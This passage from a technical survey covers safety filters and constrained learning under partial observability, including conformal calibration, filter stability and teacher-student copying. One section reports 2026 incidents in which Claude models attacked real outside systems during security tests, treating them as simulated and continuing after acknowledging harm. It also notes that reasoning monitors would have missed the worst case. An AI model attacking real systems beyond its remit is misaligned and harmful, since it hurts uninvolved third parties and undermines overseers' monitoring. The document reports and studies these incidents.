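The wax results show why accuracy can mislead. When only 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time but removes no uncertainty. The information score reveals this problem, but a low score can also mean that the encoder has dropped something visible in the image or that the classifier is too simple to find it. The wax results also come from a small test set, since Kim and colleagues kept only a tenth of their 40 trajectories for evaluation.

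The test does not detect prediction gaps. In the rice task, a robot pours from an opaque bottle, and the camera scores 0.962 because spilled rice is visible to it. The touch sensor scores only 0.221, although it is the sensor that helps the robot anticipate a spill.

### Pouring from an opaque bottle

The bottle is either empty or filled with rice, and a violation means spilling more than five grains. The robot has a camera on its wrist and a touch sensor on one finger. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on camera images and another on camera and touch data, using 650 movements, half of them with an empty bottle. The robot's usual policy, which they had trained to spill, proposes actions in chunks of 16, and the world model predicts the outcome of each chunk and gives it a probability of failure.

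The robot first poured from a filled bottle 50 times without intervention. The camera-only model gave a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one chunk.

Some of this error is unavoidable because the camera cannot see into the bottle. But half of the training bottles were full, so a tilt that would certainly spill from a full bottle should get a spill probability near 50%. The lower figures suggest that the model also misjudged something else, such as when the rice would start to fall.

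Kim and colleagues then added a filter that stops the robot when the predicted probability of failure reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the ranking of past predictions and does not require the probabilities to be correct. For each of the 50 spills, they took the model's prediction for the chunk that caused it, and they set the threshold at the sixth lowest of these predictions. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its prediction is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6 in 51, or about 12%. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

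They tested each calibrated filter on 50 filled and 50 empty bottles:

| Filter | Filled bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration reduced spills to about the intended rate for both models, though with 50 trials the true rate could be between 6% and 27%. The camera-only filter reached this rate by blocking almost every pour. It allowed pours from filled and empty bottles at nearly the same rate, so calibration had made the robot more cautious without helping it tell the bottles apart.

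The 12% target means that the filter should accept at most 12% of the movements that would spill. The share of accepted movements that spill can be higher. If half of all bottles are full, these results imply that about 44% of the pours accepted by the camera-only filter would spill, compared with 19% for the filter with touch. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues tried another remedy, training a camera-only robot with infrared data.

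### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure of how much caution a learned state forces on a filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar internal states and actions into cells and count the safe and hazardous actions recorded in each cell. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that are in cells with at least one hazardous action.

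The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter making one decision per cell must reject in order to accept no recorded hazards. Such a filter can reject a hazard only by rejecting the whole cell, including every safe action in it. Rejecting only the cells that contain recorded hazards is enough, so the filter doesn't need to reject any other safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, where a block sits in a different place in each run. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and speed do not reveal where it is. The team compared three filters, all calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards. The first used the internal state of the planner's world model, the second used a version of that state trained partly on safety labels, and the third used a separate state trained only on safety labels.

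| State used by the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's state | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's state with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety state | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The separate state let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of runs with wall contact fell from 37% to 6%, and the share with block contact fell from 11% to 1%.

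The filter using the planner's state met the overall target even though it could not detect the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the planner's state never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate state did so in 86% of pairs. The calibration guarantee averages over all hazards, so good results on walls can offset poor results on the block. A designer concerned about a particular hazard therefore needs to calibrate for it separately.

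Retraining worked here because the camera images showed the block and the planner's encoder had discarded that information. No encoder could recover the contents of the opaque bottle from an image that does not show them.

The overlap is better for comparing states than for predicting refusals. The filters in the table use trained classifiers that can make different decisions within a cell, which is why the filter using the planner's state refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The result also depends on cell size. Increasing the number of groups of internal states from 100 to 200 lowered the separate state's overlap to 37%. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and their calibration guarantee covers the random actions in the data, not actions chosen by a planner.

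### Records made by someone who saw more

The belief-cost identity also requires the agent to choose its actions from its own history. Recorded data often come from someone who could see more than the agent. Suppose a human operator drives the rover using a second camera whose images nobody stores. The operator enters tunnel A in 90% of runs when it is smooth and in 10% when it is rocky, so the records show damage in 10% of drives through tunnel A. A rover that always enters without that camera will damage its wheels half the time. A designer who trusts the records will therefore compute an expected cost of 1 instead of 5, even with many more records of the same kind.

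Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, express the difference with two formulas. Let x be the visible state, w the hidden variable and μ(a|x,w) the probability that the operator chose action a. The probability of the next visible state x′ in the records is

P_record(x′|x,a) = Σ_w P(w|x) μ(a|x,w) P(x′|x,a,w) / Σ_w P(w|x) μ(a|x,w),

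while an agent that cannot see w will face

P_use(x′|x,a) = Σ_w P(w|x) P(x′|x,a,w).

For the rover, the first formula gives a damage probability of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the second gives 0.5. The formulas agree if the operator's choice does not depend on w.

Jing and Nakahira build a safety certificate, a test that each action must pass, to keep the probability of staying safe for the rest of a run at or above 1 − ε. They write that probability as an expected reward, much as Poupart and colleagues wrote the probability of a bad event as an expected cost. They estimate it from the records with causal reinforcement learning, which corrects for the hidden influence on the operator's choices. They prove that, given suitable starting conditions, some action always passes the test.

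The correction needs extra information, such as a variable that affected the operator's choice but had no other effect on the outcome. Randomly issued instructions to use tunnel A could be such a variable. Jing and Nakahira also assume that the hidden variable depends only on the current visible state and not on its own past. Rocks that stay in place throughout a run would break this assumption unless the visible state captured everything that could be learned about them from the past. Safety must also be visible, so the method would not cover wax that overheats without changing colour. The evidence that the method works comes from numerical simulations.

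### Agents that treated real systems as simulations

In 2026, AI developers and testers reported cases in which language-model agents attacked real computer systems while describing them as simulated. These cases raise a similar question because an attack that would harm a real company appears harmless if the target is assumed to be part of an exercise. They were not constrained POMDP experiments, since nobody gave the agents a cost function or a limit on expected harm.

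Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to this mistaken belief. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. When Anthropic replayed part of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

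The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in July 2026. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this time the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

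Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in a simulator. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet connection was real. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

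A false belief about the target therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour. The model may have detected that the replays were also simulations, but this would not easily explain why its answers changed while its actions did not. An explicit prohibition had far more effect than information about the harm.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

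## What can be guaranteed when the model must be learned

A planner is given the probability of every transition and observation, but a learner must estimate these from experience. Suppose a door opens only after the right sequence of 20 left and right turns of a dial, and every wrong sequence looks the same. A planner can work out the sequence from the model, while a learner has to search through about a million possibilities. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) cites a general result that learning a near-optimal policy can take exponentially many samples, even with unlimited computing power. Guarantees for learners therefore need extra assumptions, usually that the recent past contains nearly everything the agent needs.

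### How a short memory can make a dangerous plan look safe

Because the full history keeps growing, a learner may use only a window of recent observations and actions as the state. This can change which policies appear to meet a safety limit.

Suppose the rover can take any number of free, independent readings of tunnel A, with no discounting, but remembers only the latest one. It keeps taking readings until it gets a "smooth" one, then enters. A planner that treats the latest reading as the state then assigns rocks a probability of 0.2 and computes an expected damage of 2. But even a rocky tunnel eventually produces a "smooth" reading, so the rover always enters and its real expected damage is 5. If the damage limit is 4, the planner would wrongly judge this plan safe.

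A longer window widens the gap between computed and real damage. A rover that remembers three readings can wait for three "smooth" readings in a row, which lowers the computed damage to about 0.15 but leaves the real damage at 5. The window discards earlier "rocky" readings, which are as informative as new ones because the rocks never move.

### When old observations stop mattering

Zaccaria and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming filter stability, which means that old observations lose their influence on the belief at a steady rate. Take any two histories h and h′, and add the same action a and observation o to both. For some κ between 0 and 1, the new beliefs must satisfy

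d(b after h,a,o; b after h′,a,o) ≤ (1 − κ) · d(b after h; b after h′),

where d is the total variation distance. After l shared steps, the beliefs differ by at most (1 − κ)ˡ, whatever happened before.

McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, describe two sources of stability: the state may move randomly enough to forget where it started, or the observations may reveal enough to correct an old mistake. Their test uses the overlap between the outcomes of different states, from 0 (no outcomes in common) to 1 (identical outcomes). If u is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states, and v is the same for observations, the belief is stable when

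(1 − u)(2 − v) < 1.

Random movement shrinks the distance between two beliefs by the factor 1 − u. Bayes' rule can increase it, on average by at most the factor 2 − v. In one of the paper's examples, an observation increases the average distance from 0.3 to about 0.37. The rover fails this test because its rocks never move, so u is 0.

A learned model makes stability harder to establish. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces the second factor with 4 − 3v to allow for errors in the model. With u = 0.71 and v = 0.32, the product rises from 0.49 to 0.88, so the guaranteed rate of forgetting is much lower.

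McDonald and Yüksel's test concerns the average over observations, but Zaccaria and colleagues need the distance to shrink after every possible observation. Jordan and Kamgarpour give a condition for this stronger property. They state that if every transition has probability at least α and every observation has probability at least β, then κ = Sαβ, where S is the number of states.

However, their test problem, Probe, is a counterexample. It has two hidden states that switch with probability 0.05 at each step, and a probe that identifies the state correctly 97.5% of the time. Suppose two agents start with equal probabilities for the two states. One probes once and the other twice, and every result is "state 2". Their probabilities for state 1 are then 2.5% and 0.2%, a distance of 0.023. If both probe again and get "state 1", the probabilities rise to 75% and 68%, and the distance triples to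 0.072.

Older observations can matter most just after a surprising alarm, when a safety decision may depend on them. A weaker condition could still hold in Probe, because the state keeps switching and the distance could shrink over several steps. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results can be extended to such a condition.

### How far to lower the limit

In Zaccaria and colleagues' method, a window contains the last l actions and l + 1 observations. Each window's belief is computed as if the run had started at the beginning of the window, and the belief cost becomes the window's cost. The result is a constrained decision process with finitely many visible states.

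Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1. Under filter stability, the window's belief is within (1 − κ)ˡ of the full-history belief, so the cost of one step is off by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ. The window also mispredicts the next observation, and each unit of that error can change the future cost by up to 1/(1 − γ). Adding these errors over all future steps brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). For any policy that acts on windows, the computed and real total costs therefore differ by at most

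δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

If the learner lowers its limit from ĉ to ĉ − δ(l), any policy whose computed cost meets the lower limit has a real cost of at most ĉ. The bound also guarantees that every full-history policy has a window policy whose computed reward and cost are each within δ(l) of its own. This limits how much reward the learner gives up, provided that some policy can stay below the original limit by more than 2δ(l).

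With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 200 × 0.5ˡ. At l = 4 it is 12.5, which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed 10. The bound first falls below 0.1 at l = 11. With five observations and four actions, there are 5¹² × 4¹¹ windows of that length, or about 10¹⁵, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 8,000 terabytes. Getting the bound below 0.1 requires a window of 4 steps if κ is 0.9 and 73 steps if κ is 0.1.

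More data cannot reduce δ(l). Longer windows need more data, and Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with window length. In Probe, even at their claimed rate of forgetting, guaranteeing errors of at most 0.1 in the window model's transition probabilities would take a window of about 1,200 steps and more than 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ steps of experience. Yet in simulation, their method converged to the best achievable value for each window length from one to five. The guarantee is far too pessimistic to use for deciding how much data to collect.

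### Learning with a price on cost

Zaccaria and colleagues' algorithm starts with random actions and a Lagrange multiplier λ of 0, then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the policy's total cost and, for each window and action, the future reward minus λ times the future cost.
2. Make actions with higher estimates more likely, by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its estimate and rescaling.
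3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

In the first step, the estimates treat the window as the state, although the real process depends on the full history. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) show in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* that temporal-difference learning, a standard method that updates each estimate using the next reward and the next estimate, still works despite this mismatch in problems without a cost limit. Under filter stability, the error from the mismatch shrinks exponentially as the window grows. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends this line of work to neural networks, also without a cost limit.

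For the constrained problem, Zaccaria and colleagues' main theorem bounds how far the average reward of all K policies used in training falls short of the optimum and how far their average cost exceeds the limit. Both bounds combine the window error, the estimation error and a term proportional to 1/√K. Lowering the limit by δ(l) removes the window error from the direct comparison of costs, although that error can still enter through the estimates. Zaccaria and colleagues believe this is the first finite-time guarantee for both reward and cost in constrained POMDPs with an unknown model.

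When the estimates come from experience, the guarantee also requires the policies to keep taking every action often enough. The algorithm does not ensure this, and Zaccaria and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

### Results on a grid

The algorithm was tested on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random direction. It sees one of five labels, such as "safe" or "near hazard", but 10% of the time the label is random. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the cost limit is about 0.692. The table gives averages over 10,000 rounds of training, followed by the planned policies for comparison.

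| Window length l | With limit: reward, cost | Without limit: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599, 1.374 | 0.685, 1.850 |
| 1 | 1.885, 1.233 | 1.889, 1.387 |
| 2 | 2.750, 1.023 | 2.901, 1.532 |
| 3 | 3.175, 0.991 | 2.958, 2.196 |
| 4 | 3.329, 0.929 | 3.534, 1.614 |
| Planned with full history | 3.426, 0.684 | 3.898, 1.302 |
| Planned with visible state | 4.162, 0.692 | – |

With the limit in place, each extra step of memory raised the reward and lowered the cost, but no window length met the limit on average. At l = 4, the agent earned 97% of the planned reward while exceeding the limit by 34%. The averages include the early, nearly random policies, which accounts for some of the excess. Violations fell during training, then levelled off nearer to zero for longer windows.

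Zaccaria and colleagues did not lower the limit in these runs because they did not assume κ was known. In a separate test with l = 3, they lowered it in stages to 0.336, which reduced both the real cost and the reward. In the main runs, the algorithm used exact values for each policy in the window model. Replacing these with estimates from simulated runs generally made both reward and cost worse.

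The experiment supports the claim that longer windows help, but it is a weak test of the theorem. The start and the goal are on opposite sides of the grid, so an agent at the start and one almost certainly at the goal will still have almost no possible positions in common after one more step. Their beliefs therefore do not move closer at a steady rate. The theorem's bound is also very loose. With the grid's values for l = 3, the term that shrinks with training is still about 3.6 after 10,000 rounds, compared with a measured excess of 0.30. That term would take about 13 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

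The theorem also prescribes much smaller policy updates than the main runs used, by a factor of hundreds to thousands at 1,000 rounds. With the prescribed settings, violations fell further but the reward improved much more slowly.

### What an average over training hides

Suppose half the policies in training have no safety cost and the other half have a cost of twice the limit. Their average cost meets the limit exactly, although half of them exceed it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls this error cancellation and points out that it makes the learning process itself unsafe.

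Zaccaria and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that each policy meets the limit, or that the last one performs well. To use the guarantee after training, an operator would have to pick one of the K policies at random for each run, much as with the mixture that column generation produces. The chosen policy might be an early one that breaks the limit.

Stronger results exist when the state is visible. Müller and colleagues proved that a multiplier method can keep total violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even when safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks during training. After enough rounds, its policies are nearly optimal and fully within the limit. A similar result for hidden states would also need a margin for the window error,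 and that margin could shrink only if the window grew.

Shields can keep every policy safe during training if the designer already knows enough about the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires each policy the learner uses to satisfy the safety constraint. The learner can discover the rewards by trial and error, but the shield needs a list of possible transitions in advance.

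### Several learners with different information

When several agents share a limit, each may have a different belief about the damage so far. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) studies teams whose members share a goal but make different observations. It develops a multiplier method that trains the agents together and lets them act separately. The method compresses histories independently of the multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, so the agents need not learn a new representation each time that weight changes.

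The assumptions that make learning tractable for one agent may not be enough for a group. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents forming inconsistent beliefs from their own observations. If two rovers share a damage limit and only one has seen a "rocky" reading, they can disagree about how much more damage is allowed.

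Shields can also be split among agents. In the experiments in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), local shields could improve safety while maintaining or improving task performance.

### The cost signal is an observation too

The version of Zaccaria and colleagues' algorithm that learns from experience receives the actual cost after each step. On the grid, a cost of 1 proves that the agent was in an unsafe cell. The cost is therefore better evidence of the hidden state than the agent's sensor, whose "unsafe" label can be wrong. However, the policy cannot use the cost, because the windows contain only observations and actions.

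Other papers treat rewards differently. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) follows the convention that actions do not depend on rewards received, since an agent that does not know the state does not know its reward either. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) makes the reward a function of the observation, so the reward reveals nothing the observation does not. Jordan and Kamgarpour do much the same, and explain that a reward based on the state could reveal extra information.

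A cost computed from observations can reward an agent for not looking, as the rover's observation cost did. If the cost is based on the state but the policy must ignore it, the agent can lose a useful warning. Suppose the rover reads "smooth" once and then visits the same cave ten times. If it ignores its damage and always takes tunnel A, its expected total damage is 20. If it switches to tunnel B after any damage, the expected total is 2. An agent that will still receive the cost signal after training should therefore have it in its window. If the signal is available only during training, the learner can use it, but the policy has to work without it.

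### When costs are never shown

Without a cost signal, a learner can still discover which observations tend to follow which actions, but not which hidden states are harmful. Suppose in one world, rocks damage a rover's wheels and smooth ground does not. In another, rocks are harmless, but the smooth ground is soft sand that causes the same damage. If the rover never sees the damage, its readings and rewards are the same in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart however much data it collects.

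With a limit of 2 and the correct cost table for the first world, the rover would always enter tunnel A after "smooth" and a quarter of the time after "rocky", for a reward of 11.25. To meet the limit in both worlds, it can enter tunnel A in at most 40% of runs, and its reward falls to 10.8. It could get the same reward without the sensor, because a reading that makes tunnel A safer in one world makes it more dangerous in the other.

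A guarantee must then rest on something other than the learner's data. The designer could supply a cost table, but would also have to link the learned hidden states to the states in the table. Alternatively, the learner could plan for the worst costs compatible with what it knows. Research on monitored Markov decision processes addresses this problem in a setting where the state is visible but rewards sometimes are not. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a worst-case standard of optimality for rewards that may never become observable.

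Filling the gaps by extrapolation is riskier. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) finds that learners can wrongly extend rewards from monitored to unmonitored states, which may lead to unsafe behaviour. It proposes training agents to act cautiously where they cannot see the reward.

A learner may also have to do something unrewarding to make its feedback visible. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button. If the agent assumes the best about anything unknown, it has no reason to press the button. The small coin could be worth as much as the large one and is closer, so the agent keeps collecting the small coin.

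Occasional inspections could replace a continuous cost signal. If damage of 10 occurs in 40% of runs, about 380 inspections would estimate the average damage to within 0.5, with roughly 95% confidence. If the operator inspects one run in a hundred, 380 inspections require about 38,000 runs under the same policy. The inspected runs must be chosen at random, and the rover must have no information about which runs are inspected, or the inspected runs may not represent the rest.

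## Whether true-state costs in simulation solve the problem

A simulator of the cave can assign the rover the true-state cost of its driving, while the rover still chooses its actions from its sensor readings. The position of the rocks is then privileged information, meaning data available during training but not during deployment.

With a true-state cost in simulation, the rover cannot avoid the penalty for hitting rocks by switching off its sensor, as it could with an observation cost. The engineer can also measure the damage without relying on the rover's belief, and the learner does not have to guess which hidden states are harmful.

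### A policy, two critics and a multiplier

Many of these methods are asymmetric versions of actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy. A critic estimates how much reward or cost will follow an action, and the actor learns from these estimates. Only training uses the critics, so they can receive the true state even though the actor cannot. With a cost limit, training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the histories, true states, rewards and true-state costs.
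2. Train one critic to predict future reward, Q_R(h,s,a), and another to predict future cost, Q_C(h,s,a), from the history h, the state s and the action a.
3. Make actions with a high value of Q_R − λQ_C more likely after that history, and the others less likely.
4. Raise the multiplier λ if the average measured cost of the runs is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

The fourth step uses measured costs, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the actual average cost in the simulator exceeds the limit, even if the cost critic is wrong. But a larger multiplier helps only if the critic's estimates show which actions cause the harm.

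The measurements also have to come from the current policy. In *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, Miranda and Bernardino tried updating the multiplier from stored data, which includes the costs of older policies. Learning became unstable and often produced an unsafe policy. They had estimated the whole distribution of costs, partly to base the multiplier on the worst tail, but the only stable update they found used the average cost of the current policy.

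### Why the critic needs the history too

A simpler design gives the critic the state but not the history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that this design is flawed because the state alone does not determine future reward or cost. The state determines how the world will respond, but the agent's next actions depend on its history.

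Suppose the rover enters tunnel A only if its sensor reads "smooth". In a rocky tunnel the sensor wrongly reads "smooth" 20% of the time, so a critic that receives only the state learns an expected damage of 2 for rocky tunnels and 0 for smooth ones. After a "smooth" reading, the probability of rocks is 0.2, and the critic's average estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The real expected damage is 2, because the rover is about to enter. After a "rocky" reading, the estimate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, but the real expected damage is 0, because the rover is about to take tunnel B. The estimates average 1 over both readings, which is correct, but they rank the two readings in the wrong order.

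The values from a state-only critic also don't reflect the benefit of gathering information. Taking a reading doesn't move the rocks, so the critic assigns the same value before and after it.

Baisero and Amato prove the general point with two histories that lead to the same belief but make the policy act differently, so their real values can differ. Averaging a state-only value over the belief gives the same number for both histories, and when their real values differ, that number must be wrong for at least one of them. They also show that a state-only value usually has no fixed definition, because the agent can reach the same state at different times and with different histories. The critic's target therefore shifts with each new batch of data. The problem disappears if each observation reveals the whole state and the policy needs only the latest observation, which was roughly true of the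 robot tasks in which researchers first tested state-only critics.

The correction is to give the critic both the history and the state. Its estimates then average to the right value for each history:

Σₛ b(s) Q(h,s,a) = Q(h,a).

The simulator draws true states in the right proportions, so training does not have to compute the belief b. Baisero and Amato prove this for reward, and the same argument applies to cost. For the rover, the corrected critic learns a damage of 10 for the pair "smooth reading, rocky tunnel" and 0 for the other three pairs, so the expected damage is 2 after "smooth" and 0 after "rocky".

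They compared the designs on eight navigation tasks without cost limits. In two of these, Heaven-Hell-3 and Heaven-Hell-4, an agent must choose between two exits and can learn which is good only by first visiting a priest. Only the agent with the corrected critic learned to solve them. The state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, and it was competitive in just one of the eight tasks.

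The true state gives the policy no better target than the history does. Baisero and Amato argue that the true state helps mainly because it is a convenient summary of a long history, and that in theory a state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work equally well. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain the benefit more precisely for agents with limited memory. When one memory can stand for several different beliefs, a critic given only the memory makes errors that a critic given both the memory and the state avoids. Giving the critic the state therefore removes one source of error from learning with a finite window, but the policy still has to act on the window alone.

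The critic may not need the full state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy updates. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. An engineer could therefore add a thermometer during training instead of modelling a kitchen's full state.

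### Copying a teacher that sees the state

Another common approach is to train a teacher that sees the true state, then train a student to copy the teacher's actions from ordinary observations. This is popular because learning is much easier when the state is visible, but the student can violate a safety limit that the teacher meets.

In the cave, a sighted teacher enters tunnel A only when it is clear. Its average reward is 11 and it never causes damage. A student without a sensor cannot tell the caves apart. If it copies how often the teacher takes each action, it enters tunnel A in half of all runs at random, and half of those tunnels are rocky. Its expected damage is 2.5. A sensor reduces the damage but does not remove it:

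| Policy | Reward | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted teacher | 11 | 0 |
| Student without a sensor, copying the teacher's frequencies | 11 | 2.5 |
| Student with a sensor, copying the teacher's frequencies | 11 | 1.6 |
| Student with a sensor, copying the teacher's most common action | 11 | 1 |

All four earn the same reward, so a designer who checked only the reward would think the copying had worked perfectly.

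More training would not help. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) notes that the student's maximum agreement with the teacher depends only on how ambiguous the student's observations are. For the rover with its sensor, that maximum is 80%. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search for objects, describes the gap in terms of the teacher's actions averaged over everything the student cannot observe.

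Copying the teacher's most common action does the least damage in this cave, but it can be disastrous when harm is rare and severe, because the student learns how often the teacher takes an action but not how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that, given an observation, an action has a 1% chance of costing 10,000. The teacher takes the action in the other 99% of cases, so the student always takes it, at an expected cost of 100.

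The teacher also has no use for a sensor, so if switching it on takes any effort, the teacher leaves it off and the student never learns to use it. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) finds a similar problem in vision models whose teacher receives an image already cropped to the relevant part. The student can copy the teacher's answers but gets no example of how to find that part.

### When copying works

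Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, an analysis first released in December 2024, show that copying can fail even in a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. They measure how informative the observations are with a number γ (here not the discount factor), which is 1 when an observation reveals the state. For any γ below 1, there is a problem in which the copied policy falls short of the best possible policy by at least

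(1 − ε)(1 − γ) / 4,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε can be as small as one likes. Unlimited data do not help. The rover's sensor has a γ of 0.6, and for that value the shortfall can be about 0.1.

They also give a condition under which copying is efficient. The first observation must identify the state, and after that the previous state, the action and the new observation must determine the next state exactly. The rover problem fails the first requirement, because a reading leaves a 20% chance of being wrong about the state.

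*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies observations that nearly reveal the state. It defines the decodability error as 1 minus the highest probability in the belief, averaged over histories. If a student draws a state from its correct belief and does what the teacher would do in that state, the total variation distance between the teacher's runs and the student's is at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. For the rover's one decision, the error is 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.4. Since damage is at most 10, the student's expected damage is at most 4 above the teacher's. The actual difference is 1.6.

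In simulated walking tasks with camera images, Song and colleagues found that copying a teacher became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could improve the student. A teacher trained this way tends to act similarly in similar states, so small errors in the student's estimate of the state matter less.

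A more direct remedy is to let the teacher act only on information that it shares with the student, as *RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) do. In the cave, a teacher with this restriction could no longer avoid every rock, and the damage it took in training would indicate that the student would be damaged too.

Cai and colleagues also improve on the asymmetric critic. The usual method learns only from the histories that occur in its runs, and they prove that under standard assumptions it can need an impractical number of them. Their alternative first learns an approximate belief from the simulator's true states. It then updates the policy for every short history z at once, by averaging the critic over that belief:

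new π(a|z) ∝ old π(a|z) · exp(η Σₛ b(s|z) Q(z,s,a)),

where η is a step size. The number of runs then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the computing time grows somewhat faster. This guarantee is for reward. A constrained version could replace Q with Q_R − λQ_C, but a proof would also have to cover the changing multiplier.

### Training a camera with infrared images

Privileged information can come from a real sensor as well as from a simulator. In their wax-heating experiment, Kim and colleagues used a robot that leaves the pan on the hot plate unless a filter intervenes. They compared the filters with and without an infrared camera to a third filter, which used only the ordinary camera. The third filter's world model had learned to predict both infrared and ordinary images, so it needed the infrared camera only during training. All three filters learned from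 180 recorded lifts.

Each filter ran 20 times. The last column gives the brightness of the wax in the infrared image when the filter intervened, with the standard deviation. A brightness of 0.75 corresponds to the limit of 72°C.

| Camera in use | Images the model learned to predict | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
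| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third filter learned from the infrared training to lift the pan, but not when to lift it. It lifted the pan every time, though earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. By the mutual-information test, its images removed only 15% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was currently too hot, no better than before. Its predictions did improve, with the F1 score for 16 steps ahead rising from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model with both cameras. The camera-only model had wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating, much as the thermal unicycle's model made leaving the plate look dangerous.

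The failure labels came from the infrared images, so even the filter that failed had learned from accurate information about harm. A correct cost signal was not enough, because the model also had to learn how the hidden temperature responds to the robot's actions.

The test leaves some doubt about how useful the third filter would be in a kitchen. A robot that lifted every pan immediately would also score 100%, because the experiment did not require the robot to heat the wax for any minimum time. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 80%.

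### Results on simulated and real robots

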